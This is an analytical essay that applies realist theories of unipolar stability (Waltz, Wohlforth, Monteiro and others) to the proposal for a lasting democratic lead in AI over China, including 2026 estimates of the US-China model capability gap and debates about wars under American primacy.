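# Unipolar stability and the case for a lasting democratic lead in AI

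## Polarity, stability and what an AI lead consists of

Unipolar stability is the claim, from the realist school of international relations, that the strongest states do not fight each other when one of them is far stronger than the rest. Realists explain what states do mainly by the distribution of power among them. Since 2024, several AI executives and strategists have proposed that the United States and its allies build a lasting lead over China in artificial intelligence, and some of them say that such a lead would keep the peace. Their argument resembles the realist claim applied to a new kind of power. Whether it is the same claim depends on what an AI lead consists of and on what "stability" means, a term that has confused even the theorists.

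### Anarchy, polarity and balancing

Realists start from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could enforce rules on them. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, no such authority could force Iraq out. Kuwait got its territory back because a coalition led by the United States chose to fight for it. Under anarchy, states have to care how strong their neighbors are, whatever those neighbors currently intend.

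A great power, as Kenneth Waltz, the American theorist who shaped postwar realism, described it, has "global interests which it can care for unaided". Polarity is the number of such states. Europe in 1914 was multipolar, with several great powers. The Cold War was bipolar, with the United States and the Soviet Union far stronger than any other state. The Soviet collapse left a unipolar system, with the United States far stronger than the rest, and scholars have argued ever since about how long that would last.

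In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro divides states below the great powers into major and minor powers. A major power cannot project force around the world as the leading state can, but it has a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war. He puts every nuclear-armed state other than the United States in this class, including both China and North Korea. Minor powers, such as Japan, cannot deter the leading state on their own. Under this scheme, China could fall far behind in AI and remain a major power, as long as the technology did not undo its nuclear deterrent.

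Preponderance is a power advantage so large that no rival, alone or in a likely coalition, can match it. Late nineteenth-century Britain wanted something like it at sea and required the Royal Navy to equal the next two navies combined. The United States had a larger advantage after the Cold War. Monteiro, in *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, counted seventeen other ocean-going war fleets and found the US fleet larger than all of them together. A preponderant state still does not control the others. Monteiro would call a state that could dictate the foreign policy of all the others a hegemon, and the international system would then be a hierarchy instead of an anarchy.

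An advantage in one weapon is also not enough to make a state a unipole. Monteiro does not count the United States of 1945–49 as one, although it alone had the atomic bomb, because the Soviet Union had unquestioned conventional superiority on the Eurasian landmass. Anyone who expects an AI lead to produce unipolarity has to explain why AI would be different, perhaps because it improves so many other kinds of power at once.

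States that fear a stronger one can balance against it. Internal balancing means building up one's own capabilities, as Germany did before 1914 when it built battleships to challenge the British navy. External balancing means forming alliances, as France and Russia did against Germany in the 1890s. A state can instead side with the stronger power, which realists call bandwagoning. How far a state can balance internally depends on its latent power, which is the wealth, population and technology it could still turn into military force.

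### Peace, durability and the two realist traditions

Stability can mean peace (the absence of great-power war) or durability (the persistence of a distribution of power), and a system can have one without the other. The superpowers never fought each other during the Cold War, but the bipolar system ended after some four decades, when the Soviet Union let go of its client states in Eastern Europe in 1989 and broke up two years later. Europe had several great powers from the seventeenth century to 1945, a durable distribution of power under which they repeatedly went to war with one another.

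In "The Stability of a Bipolar World" (1964), Waltz defined stability by both a system's durability and "the peacefulness of adjustment within it". By 1979 he had dropped the peace requirement, and in 1993 he wrote that conflating peace with stability had been a mistake. William Wohlforth, a political scientist, restored the peace requirement in "The Stability of a Unipolar World" (1999). Monteiro, who traces this history in a footnote, abandons the word "stability" altogether.

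A system with only one great power cannot have a war between two great powers, as Monteiro grants. The claim that unipolarity prevents great-power war is therefore true by definition, unless "great-power war" also includes a war between the leading state and a strong runner-up. Advocates of an AI lead worry about a war of this kind, between the United States and China.

The definition of success also depends on whether "stability" means a lasting lead or peace. An American AI lead could last twenty years and still end in a war over Taiwan, or China could erase it in a year without any violence following.

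Realists have long disagreed about which distribution of power favors peace. In the balance-of-power tradition, rough equality restrains states because they hold back when they don't expect to win without unacceptable losses. If one state pulls far ahead, it is less constrained, and others arm or form alliances out of fear. Waltz preferred two equal powers to five because each would have only one rival to watch and would be less likely to miscalculate.

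Realists in the other tradition expect concentrated power to produce peace. They think war is most likely when two contenders are close enough in power that both can hope to win, and that a wide gap removes the weaker one's hope. Wohlforth's account of American primacy is the best-known modern version of this view. Both camps treat war as a calculated choice, but they disagree about whether the greater danger is a strong state that nothing restrains or a rival that has almost caught up.

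### Weights, compute and distillation

A trained AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights, which training has adjusted until the model gives useful outputs. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026 by the Chinese start-up Moonshot, has about 3 trillion weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model, and the developer cannot stop them.

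The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this routinely. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese model's weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran the model on its own cloud servers without sending any queries to Z.ai. It could do this because Z.ai publishes the weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) contrasts such open-weight models with Claude and GPT, which customers can use only through an API, an interface that returns the model's answers without giving access to the model itself. A thief who copied a closed model's weights would be in roughly the same position as CAISI with GLM-5.2, with the whole model but still needing machines to run it on.

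Those machines are compute, the chips and data centers that developers use to train and run models. Most of the chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. A state that steals a rival's weights does not get the rival's compute. If it has few chips of its own, it can run the same model but fewer copies of it, and it will struggle more to train the next one.

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. Developers distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones that imitate them. A competitor can also do this without permission by collecting a model's answers through its API. The Decoder reported that a White House official accused Moonshot of doing this to Anthropic. Distillation produces an approximation of the original model, whereas stealing the weights gives an exact copy.

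### Leads in capability, compute and adoption

The most publicized lead is in model capability, meaning what a country's best models can do. A country with a lead in compute has more computing power to train and run models. One with a lead in adoption is further along in using them across its economy and armed forces. A country can be ahead in one of these and behind in another, and different policies protect each. Security at the labs protects capability and export controls protect compute, but neither does much for adoption.

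Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, describes the AI world as "bipolar" in *The AI Balance of Power*. The United States produced forty notable models in 2024, China fifteen and Europe three. The compute gap looked wider. In May 2025, about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance was in the United States and 15 percent was in China.

Adoption is harder to measure. Segal reports that middle powers such as India, Japan and the Gulf states hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* makes a similar point, attributing Chinese developers' interest in "other axes of progress" to constraints on their industry and Beijing's policy focus.

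Latent power becomes military power when armed forces put it to use, and in AI that depends heavily on relations between governments and companies. American AI is overwhelmingly private. By Segal's figures, Washington spent roughly $3.3 billion on nondefense AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while US private investment exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in late 2025 and early 2026 over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and labeled the company a supply chain risk even as its Claude model was supporting US operations in Iran. China has spent a decade on what it calls military-civil fusion, a plan to get technologies like AI to its army faster, and Segal counts the steadier relationship between party and firms among China's advantages. A model's release date is therefore a poor guide to when an army can use it, though none of this proves that China's forces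 use AI better.

### The capability gap in late 2026

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight Chinese model was 93 days behind the American frontier, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which used an index from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached three months earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

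The lag in days depends on when and how it is measured. It was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it then grew by a day each day because no better Chinese open-weight model appeared. Using October 23, when Moonshot unveiled the model, gives 52 days. The method also leaves out Chinese models whose weights are private. And "the American frontier" was one company's. Franzen noted that Kimi, at its launch, outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another Artificial Analysis index.

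US government testers found larger gaps earlier in the year. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind in the spring. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as an American model from the previous December, which makes six months. CAISI is part of the government of one of the contestants, so its method deserves a look. It borrows from the statistics of school exams and treats models as students and tasks as questions. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

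σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model that meets a task exactly at its own level succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates θ for every model from all the results together, then looks up when the best American model had the same θ. On the resulting scale OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, which means that the American model had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

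DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. The difference came largely from the choice of tests. DeepSeek reported benchmarks on which its model was roughly level with American models. CAISI, which had committed to its test suite before it saw any results, included some tests that are not public. On one of these, in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and DeepSeek 44. On a public set of high school mathematics problems, GPT-5.5 scored 100 and DeepSeek 97.

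That contrast helps explain why others found almost no gap. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7 percent ahead in March. When both countries' models score near the maximum on a test, the percentage gap between them has to be small. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compared several sources and found gaps of 1.4 to 6.8 percent, depending on the metric. It also found that developers' self-reported scores were about five percentage points too high, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. So DeepSeek's flattering numbers are not evidence that Chinese companies in particular overstate their results.

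The lag does seem to have shortened over a longer period. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, calculated from data running to December 2025 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. For the first months of 2026, it found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were four months behind the best closed models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used a different method and estimated 4.4 months. The gap is wider in hacking skills, which bear more directly on military power. Barry measured it for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

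The time-based estimates for 2026 run from roughly two to eight months, and I trust the middle of that range more than either end.

 Released models may mislead in either direction, because, as Raschka cautions, labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

The value of a lead of a few months depends on how fast AI is improving. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in July that Moonshot's previous model was about six months behind and that its benchmark results overstated its ability. He added that the lag was shorter than before but that "the months are denser now", meaning that the same delay covers more ground when progress speeds up. A three-month lead might widen by itself if AI systems come to do much of the work of improving AI. Otherwise, three months is a short wait for a rival. The 2026 measurements do not show preponderance, since a rival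 that matches the best model of a few months earlier can still compete. Advocates of a lasting lead are therefore asking the United States and its allies to create, while China watches, a preponderance in AI that they do not yet have.

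## The argument that one dominant state keeps the great powers at peace

The best-known argument that one dominant state keeps the peace is about the United States after the Cold War. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) argued that American dominance would be both durable and peaceful, and that the main danger was an American withdrawal from world affairs. Most commentators in the 1990s expected that dominance to be short and to lead to conflict. Wohlforth's arguments for peace and for durability have separate premises, so one could be right even if the other is wrong. Both draw partly on older theories about what happens when a challenger catches up with a leading state.

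### Organski and Gilpin on challengers

A. F. K. Organski, an American political scientist, set out power transition theory in *World Politics* (1958). He pictured the world's states as a pyramid. The dominant state at the top has largely written the rules and is content with them, while some of the states below it are not. Industrialization makes states grow at different speeds, and eventually a large, dissatisfied one approaches the dominant state's strength. Organski thought major wars start around this point, and that a wide gap keeps the peace because the weaker side doesn't dare to attack and the stronger side has no need to. With Jacek Kugler, he tested the idea in *The War Ledger* (1980) on the largest wars between 1870 and 1945. War broke out in about half of the periods in which one contender was overtaking another, and in none of the others, though the test covered only a handful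 of wars.

Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), tried to explain why dominant states lose their position. In his account, the winner of a great war arranges borders, trade rules and the ranking of states to suit itself. Weaker states mostly defer to the leader without a fight because everyone knows who would win. But maintaining this order becomes more expensive over time, while the leader's technology and methods spread to other states. Eventually the ranking no longer matches the distribution of power. A rising state then tries to change the rules if it expects to gain more than it would lose, and Gilpin thought that another great war usually decided which state would set them.

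Wohlforth agreed with Gilpin that a clear ranking of states prevents rivalry. He differed mainly on timing, because he thought America's advantages would take a very long time to erode.

### The premises about peace

Wohlforth's main premise is that states don't compete for leadership they have no chance of winning. Germany before 1914 and the Soviet Union after 1945 each had some chance of success against the leading state of its time. After 1991 no government could sensibly adopt a policy that required defeating the United States in a war or outlasting it in a long rivalry. Nor would any government want to attract what Wohlforth called "the focused enmity of the United States".

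William Wohlforth and his Dartmouth colleague Stephen Brooks later added, in *American Primacy in Perspective* (2002), that if the leader is too strong for anyone to balance, mistakes have fewer chances to cause a war. States that try to balance each other can misjudge each other's strength, misread each other's intentions and start arms races.

The argument also covers quarrels among the other major states. Wohlforth thought the United States had the means and the motive to maintain alliances and other security institutions that calm these quarrels. If Washington guarantees Japan's safety, Japan needs fewer weapons of its own and China has less to fear from Japan. If two major states come into conflict, the one Washington supports will almost certainly prevail, so the other has little reason to start a fight.

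Even some who expected American dominance to end accepted that it kept the great powers at peace. Charles Kupchan, writing in the collection *America Unrivaled* (2002), thought the worst consequence of an American retreat would be the return of national rivalries inside Europe and East Asia.

Wohlforth expected weaker states to side with the leader as long as balancing against it was too burdensome. Monteiro reports that Wohlforth limited his claim, writing that it "applies with less force" to competition between regional powers, or between a second-tier state and a small one without close ties to the leader. American strength matters only where the United States chooses to use it. Monteiro objects that a dominant state may itself fight wars against weak ones. In *Review of Unrest Assured*, Wohlforth (2012) conceded that his case for peace was incomplete without the leader's choice to stay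 engaged.

Kupchan doubted that Americans would keep making that choice. A month into the bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, with no American casualties, the House of Representatives split 213 to 213 on a resolution that merely endorsed the campaign. By the end of the decade, only 2 or 3 percent of Americans called foreign policy a primary concern. His forecast of an early retreat was premature, since American troops then spent two decades in Afghanistan. But whether Americans keep making that choice depends on domestic politics, and no lead in power can guarantee it.

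### A gap that nobody can misread

Wohlforth treats the size requirement as a threshold in his chapter of *America Unrivaled*. Below a certain concentration of power in the strongest state, other states can still combine against it, and its further growth gives them more reason to. Above the threshold, a counterbalance becomes "prohibitively costly", and further growth makes the leader's position safer. A widening lead can therefore increase the danger of resistance before reducing it.

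Wohlforth's main example is Napoleon's empire. By May 1811 France had defeated five coalitions, and Russia, the only continental power still able to resist, was collaborating with France against Britain. Wohlforth thinks France had passed the threshold for a few years and might have dominated Europe for decades if it had been somewhat stronger and less reckless. The wars in Spain and Russia then showed that France was weaker than other governments had believed, and they joined the winning side one by one.

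The Napoleonic case also shows why the gap has to be unambiguous. Governments act on their estimates of power, and when one state's lead is modest, those estimates can easily differ enough for both sides to expect to win. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009), in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, accordingly call a system unipolar only if one state's capabilities put it "unambiguously in a class by itself". The more clearly a state meets that standard, the more confidently they expect the effects that theorists attribute to unipolarity.

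Their definition requires superiority in every relevant category of power because, Wohlforth argues, states compete where they are strong. If the leader excels in only one category, other states will try to make another count for more and will be slower to accept its leadership as legitimate.

In *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War* (2009), Wohlforth later gave a psychological reason for wanting a clear ranking. He argued that people care about relative status apart from any security or wealth it brings, so an unclear ranking gives states something to fight over even when they have no other quarrel. He admitted that this is hard to test because governments pursue status together with their other aims.

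### Why he expected the lead to last

Much of the case for durability rests on the breadth of American power. In his 2002 chapter, Wohlforth calculated that the United States accounted for 55 percent of military spending and 80 percent of military research among the world's seven most powerful states. It also had 43 percent of their economic output and 40 percent of their high-technology production. Yet it spent only 3 to 4 percent of its GDP on its military. Earlier leading states had been either great naval and commercial powers or great land powers. Britain had 24 percent of the six leading powers' output in the early 1870s, the same share as the United States. Even at the height of British power, France and Russia spent more on their militaries than Britain did and had larger armies.

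The figures that Ikenberry and colleagues collected for 2006 give a similar picture. They divide the combined output and military spending of the seven major powers as follows:

| State | Share of GDP (%) | Share of military spending (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States | 46.1 | 65.6 |
| Japan | 15.2 | 5.4 |
| Germany | 10.1 | 4.6 |
| China | 9.2 | 6.1 |
| Britain | 8.3 | 7.3 |
| France | 7.8 | 6.6 |
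| Russia | 3.4 | 4.3 |

These output figures use market exchange rates, which put China's economy at about a fifth the size of America's in 2006. Adjusted for China's lower prices, it was already more than two fifths the size.

Geography is the other main reason to expect American dominance to last. The United States has oceans on two sides and weak or friendly neighbors on the others, so it is less vulnerable and less threatening than earlier dominant states. China, Russia, Japan and Germany all have capable neighbors. If China tried to build forces that could match America's worldwide, Japan and India would feel threatened long before it finished. They would arm themselves or move closer to Washington, so China would face stronger opposition in its own region before it had constrained the United States at all.

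Events have partly confirmed this. Japan decided in 2022 to raise its military spending to 2 percent of GDP, mainly because of China. But China's neighbors have only made its rise harder and have not stopped it.

An alliance against the United States would face further obstacles. Every state would benefit from a restored balance of power whether or not it helped restore it, so each would prefer to leave the work to others. A state that joined would also give up some independence, and might worry more about its new allies than about the distant United States. Moreover, American dominance was already in place. Brooks and Wohlforth could find precedents for coalitions that stopped a state from becoming dominant, but none for subordinate states that combined to bring down an already dominant state.

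Wohlforth cited the 1990s as evidence, because most major powers cut their military spending after the Soviet collapse. China was an exception in his own table, with spending that rose from an estimated $15 billion in 1996 to $23 billion in 2000, in constant dollars. That was less than a tenth of the American military budget, so it seemed unimportant, but China was also the state with the most room to grow.

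### Whether unbalanced power provokes balancing

Waltz and Christopher Layne, another realist, disputed the premise that other states would accept American dominance. In 1993 both predicted that new great powers would soon rise against it, and Layne expected this between 2000 and 2010. In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Layne called these predictions "wrong" and gave three reasons. He and Waltz had not seen that major states would feel pressure to align with the United States as well as to balance against it. They had overlooked the internal problems of Russia, China, Germany and Japan. They had also not understood that an established dominant state is harder to balance against than a rising one.

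Layne still thought the underlying reasoning was correct and that China's rise might belatedly confirm it. Waltz likewise held that a balance would return eventually, though he could not derive a date from his theory. Such a prediction is hard to refute, and it gives little guidance to a government that wants to know whether its lead will last ten years or fifty. Wohlforth deserves credit for making a prediction that was easier to refute.

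Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), also explained why good behavior by the leader would not be enough. He cited Immanuel Kant's view that a more powerful neighbor can injure a weaker state by its condition alone, before it acts. Under anarchy, states cannot be sure that a friend will not become an enemy. Waltz did not think democracy solved this problem, and called "the internal excellence of states" a "brittle basis of peace". His objection applies to the idea that China could relax about a large AI lead because democracies held it.

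Wohlforth replies that states may well resent or fear the leader but lack the ability to balance against it effectively, and won't try if they expect to lose more than they gain. Layne answered that they have cheaper options than an immediate arms race. A state can use what he called "economic prebalancing", closing the economic and technological gap first and leaving the military build-up for later. He thought China was already doing this in 2006. This seems to me a more serious problem for Wohlforth than the failed predictions of the 1990s, because a state with low military spending may be catching up rather than accepting the leader's dominance.

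Other scholars thought balancing had already begun in a milder form. Robert Pape, T. V. Paul and Stephen Walt described "soft balancing", in which states use diplomacy, international institutions and law to restrain the leading state without confronting it militarily. French, German and Russian opposition to the 2003 invasion of Iraq was the standard example.

Brooks and Wohlforth replied that governments oppose American policies for many ordinary reasons, such as trade, regional disputes and domestic politics, and that scholars should speak of balancing only when the aim is to restrain American power as such. They had made a similar argument in 2002 about the "strategic partnership" between China and Russia. Neither country took on a demanding commitment, and President Vladimir Putin moved quickly toward Washington after the September 11 attacks. Russia's arms sales to China helped China's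 weak military and Russia's struggling arms industry. In the preface to *World Out of Balance* (2008), they recall planning a paper to show that the major theories implied strong outside constraints on American power. They dropped it because they found that the theories either didn't imply such constraints or had little evidence behind them.

They were probably right that much of what scholars called soft balancing was ordinary diplomacy, and it certainly did not prevent the Iraq war. But a definition of balancing that includes only arms and alliances also excludes a state that spends twenty years catching up in technology.

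### The argument after China's rise

Wohlforth wrote in 1999 that for many decades no state would be able to take on the United States in "any of the underlying elements of power". In 2002 he and Brooks cited estimates from China's intelligence agency that China would have between a third and a little over half of America's overall capabilities by 2020. By that year China's economy was about 70 percent as large as America's at market exchange rates. Economic size is only one part of national power, but it was the part in which China was expected to catch up first.

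In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-first Century*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2016) distinguished one superpower, one state that might eventually become another, and several ordinary great powers, rather than simply counting poles. They expected slow change in large part because modern weapons are so hard to design and operate that a country with a big economy can no longer quickly build a superpower's armed forces.

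*The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023) accepted that the United States had become less dominant but still placed it safely above China. The paper argued that no third state would catch up with those two for decades unless one of them collapsed. Only India has a large enough population, and it is too poor. This is a good argument against multipolarity, but it leaves open whether the system has become bipolar.

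Joshua Shifrinson, replying in *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), thinks that unipolarity is over. In his view, a great power needs enough capable technology to affect major international decisions, but it need not have the best. China had almost no computer industry of its own in the late 1980s and is now a major chip producer. He doubts that America's technological lead would decide a war with China. Peter Toft, in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, also sees a Sino-American bipolar system emerging and expects the transition to disrupt existing patterns of rivalry and conflict.

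Wohlforth's durability claim has therefore fared worse than his claim about peace. The United States has fought no war with another major power since 1991. That record fits his theory, but it also fits explanations based on nuclear weapons or trade, and Monteiro considers the unipolar era too short to test such theories. If Shifrinson is right, the peace between the United States and China has also outlasted the unipolarity that supposedly produced it, which is another reason for caution.

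### What an AI lead would have to achieve

Wohlforth's argument applies to AI only if superiority in AI would bring superiority in power generally. Otherwise, as his account of lopsided powers implies, China could compete in missiles, shipbuilding or nuclear weapons instead.

The lead would also have to be large enough for Chinese leaders to conclude that they could not win a war or a long rivalry. At AI's present pace, a gap of a few months gives them no reason to think so. Until the lead passes Wohlforth's threshold, each increase could give China more reason to resist.

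Both governments would have to recognize the gap. If Washington believed CAISI's estimate of DeepSeek's lag and Beijing believed the much shorter lag implied by DeepSeek's own results, they could enter a crisis with incompatible expectations. Secret models make this mismatch worse, and so would a theft the victim had not noticed.

Geography would help less than it did in 1999. An ocean makes it harder to move an army but does little to stop the spread of software or research. A new data center in China is also likely to alarm Japan or India less than a new fleet would, so China could get further in AI before its neighbors reacted. Control over advanced chips might take the place of the oceans, but only while China could not make or buy enough of them.

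Wohlforth's premise about other states' quarrels means that the United States would still have to stay engaged abroad and use its lead to reassure those states. It would also lack an advantage it had in 1991, when potential challengers faced a country that was already dominant. In AI, its closest competitor still has time to respond.

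## The wars of a unipolar world

A world in which the strongest states never fight each other can still have many wars. Monteiro, who taught political science at Yale, built his reply to Wohlforth on this point. He agrees that the other major powers have little reason to challenge the leader. But the United States spent much of the period after the Cold War fighting weak states, and he thinks this was partly because it had no rival.

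### Thirteen years out of twenty-two

By Monteiro's count, the United States was at war in thirteen of the twenty-two years from 1990 to 2011. It fought Iraq over Kuwait in 1991 and Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, then invaded Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. Those two decades make up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the country's years at war.

To compare this record with earlier periods, he counts in great-power years, one for each calendar year that a state is a great power. The United States and the Soviet Union together added 88 between 1946 and 1989. His data on wars come from the Correlates of War project, a standard academic dataset, and he includes only wars between states.

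| | Multipolar, 1816–1945 | Bipolar, 1946–89 | Unipolar, 1990–2011 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Great-power years at war | 143 | 14 | 13 |
| Share of years at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| New wars per great-power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the bottom row gives the probability of war per great power in any given year, and the multipolar era had several great powers. Monteiro describes it as the probability that a war involving any great power would break out that year. The multipolar era saw 33 wars involving a great power in 130 calendar years, or about one every four years, compared with one every five and a half years in the unipolar era. Only the Cold War stands out on this measure, with three wars in 44 years.

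The 59 percent also depends on counting the long occupations of Iraq and Afghanistan as wars between states. Wohlforth (2012) pointed out in *Article Review 17* that both countries soon had internationally recognized governments that accepted American help against insurgents. Counting only the years in which the United States went to war with another government (1991, 1999, 2001 and 2003) lowers the share to 18 percent, the same as in the multipolar era. The Cold War figure seems to follow this stricter rule. Korea and Vietnam account for nearly all of its fourteen war years, so it can't include the decade or so that Soviet troops spent fighting insurgents in Afghanistan. Adding ten years for that war would raise the Cold War's share from 16 to about 27 percent.

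### A weak state without a sponsor

During the Cold War, a weak state in trouble with one superpower could often turn to the other. When Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt in 1956, Moscow threatened to retaliate, and Washington, wary of Soviet action, urged its allies to pull back. A quarrel with a weak state could become a confrontation between superpowers, so both had reason to be cautious. After 1989, no other country could protect a weak state from the United States in this way. "We don't have a patron anymore," Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained after his country's defeat in 1991.

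In Monteiro's view, other major powers are poor substitutes for a superpower ally. Their own nuclear weapons protect them, they cannot send large forces far from home, and they benefit from good relations with the leading power. Serbia counted on Russia during the Kosovo war, but less than two months after the bombing began, Russia was pressing Serbia to accept a settlement.

Most weak states therefore let the leader's preferences limit their foreign policy. Some find this unacceptable and resist, especially if the leader protects a regional enemy. Monteiro calls these states "recalcitrant minor powers". Even if the leader wants only to keep things as they are, they cannot know that it will still want that in ten years. A government that finds the existing situation intolerable will take large risks to change it, as Egypt and Syria did when they attacked a stronger Israel in 1973.

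Such a state has to rely on its own arms. It strengthens its defenses, prepares to fight in ways that offset the leader's superiority and, if it can, seeks nuclear weapons. The leader demands that the state end its nuclear program, because a nuclear-armed government would be very hard to coerce or overthrow and the state's neighbors might start arming too. The weak state would probably lose a war over this demand, but complying would certainly leave it vulnerable, so it may refuse. The leader then has a reason to attack before the weapons are ready.

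War can also start without an arms program. A weak state may make a small gain believing that the leading state will tolerate it, as Iraq did when Saddam Hussein seized Kuwait.

One war can encourage another. Two weeks after Baghdad fell in 2003, North Korea told the United States it had nuclear weapons. A war also occupies the leading state's forces and attention. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought in the Kargil sector of Kashmir in 1999 while the United States was bombing Yugoslavia. Monteiro treats this overlap as support for his theory, though he notes that Pakistan had planned such an operation years before, so the timing may be a coincidence.

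### What the dominant state can choose

Wohlforth assumed that the leader would stay engaged and defend the status quo. Monteiro calls this strategy defensive dominance, in which the leader tries to preserve existing borders, alignments and the distribution of power. He thinks the United States followed it in most regions during the 1990s, and that it still led to the wars over Kuwait and Kosovo.

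Under offensive dominance, the leader tries to change at least one of these in its own favor. The United States did this in the Middle East after September 2001 by replacing hostile governments. This strategy is more dangerous for weak states, because even those that have not started to arm may face demands they cannot safely accept.

Disengagement means leaving other regions to manage their own affairs. It would spare American soldiers, but Monteiro expects that regional rivals, including major powers, would then arm and sometimes fight. It would also have to be complete, because a leader that kept some alliances and foreign bases would still frighten weak states while protecting its friends less. The prediction has not been tested directly because the United States has never disengaged worldwide, although it largely withdrew from Africa after leaving Somalia in 1994.

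The leader's strategy therefore affects who fights, but none of the three strategies brings general peace. The leader faces a hard choice because disengagement, which is safest for its own troops, would let other states build up their forces and eventually end its preponderance.

### Unipolarity or American choices

In his 2012 review, Wohlforth praised the theory but rejected its headline claim. He called the thirteen war years "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'" and described unipolarity as "The Most Peaceful. Ever." The world after 1990 was less violent than in any earlier period since the seventeenth century, whether measured by the number of wars, the number of people killed, the chance that any given state is at war or the military's share of the economy.

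Wohlforth has mostly won this part of the dispute. Monteiro (2014), in *The Sources of Conflict under Unipolarity*, acknowledged a "relatively low level of overall international conflict" alongside the high level of American military activity. He went further in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3*, a debate about his book with Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues (2015), where he said it was futile to compare how warlike different systems were because wars are too rare. The remaining question is why the United States itself fought so often.

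Eleven of the thirteen war years fall between 2001 and 2011, which points to the September 11 attacks and the decisions that followed. In the eleven years before that, the United States was at war in only two, but it entered two new wars in each period. Four wars are a tiny sample, but they suggest that American readiness to start a war didn't change much in 2001. The later wars lasted far longer because the United States chose to occupy two countries and rebuild their governments, which the distribution of power did not require.

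Afghanistan fits the theory worst. The Taliban sheltered the group that attacked New York and Washington, but they were not close to a nuclear weapon and had not annexed a neighbor. Wohlforth found it hard to connect their behavior, or al-Qaeda's, to incentives created by unipolarity.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq fits much better, and it is the one major war that Monteiro, in the roundtable, attributed to fear of a weak state's nuclear program. But the political scientist Jeffrey Taliaferro asked why the Bush administration attacked Iraq, whose weapons programs were largely defunct, when Iran had an active one. He thought domestic politics and faulty intelligence explained the choice. Monteiro replied that September 11 had made Washington less willing to tolerate uncertainty about Iraq's weapons. That is plausible, but it attributes the invasion to a terrorist attack rather than to American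 preponderance, which was the same in August 2001 as in October.

Wohlforth himself thinks unipolarity permitted these wars but did not make them inevitable. The United States turned to proxy wars and covert operations after Korea and Vietnam, although the world was still bipolar, and he hoped it would learn a similar lesson from Iraq. His examples also cast doubt on how well a sponsor protects a state from attack, since the United States fought North Korea and North Vietnam even though both had powerful allies. Alliances may even make such wars longer and deadlier.

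Michael Beckley, another participant in the roundtable, doubted that the nuclear problem was specific to unipolarity. He pointed out that no state had begun a new nuclear weapons program since 1991, and that Iraq, Iran and North Korea had all started theirs during the Cold War. He added that a sole great power has less reason to care about a weak state's defiance, because no rival gains from it. Monteiro answered that most states with a motive to seek the bomb already had programs by 1991. He argued that such a state gains more from the bomb when it has no sponsor, and that the sole great power risks less by attacking it.

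Layne agreed that unipolarity is prone to war but offered a simpler explanation. A state that nobody can restrain will be tempted to use its strength, and it will fight in unimportant places to prove its resolve. Monteiro objected that a constant temptation cannot explain why wars happen at some times and not at others. The objection is fair, though Layne's account explains Afghanistan and Kosovo more easily than a theory built around nuclear weapons does.

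In *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?*, Terhalle (2011) argued that disputes no longer pull great powers into opposing camps as they once did. He also thought Monteiro had neglected domestic politics, the economic side of small states' security, and the chance that American diplomacy could avert wars. He went too far in calling Monteiro's theory deterministic, because Monteiro says explicitly that the distribution of power makes some wars more likely but does not determine which states will fight. Terhalle's point about diplomacy is stronger. Libya gave up its nuclear program in 2003 and Iran accepted limits in 2015, although both did so under the threat of force. But in June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, which is closer to what Monteiro expected.

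On balance, the evidence supports a modest version of his theory. Having no rival made it easier for the United States to attack weak states and helps explain why other powers could not stop the invasion of Iraq, but it does not explain most of the thirteen years of war.

### The accommodation condition

Monteiro also disagreed with Wohlforth about why American preponderance might last. Wohlforth thought the gap was too wide for anyone to close, whereas Monteiro thought China could mount a military challenge if it wanted to, and asked what would lead it to do so.

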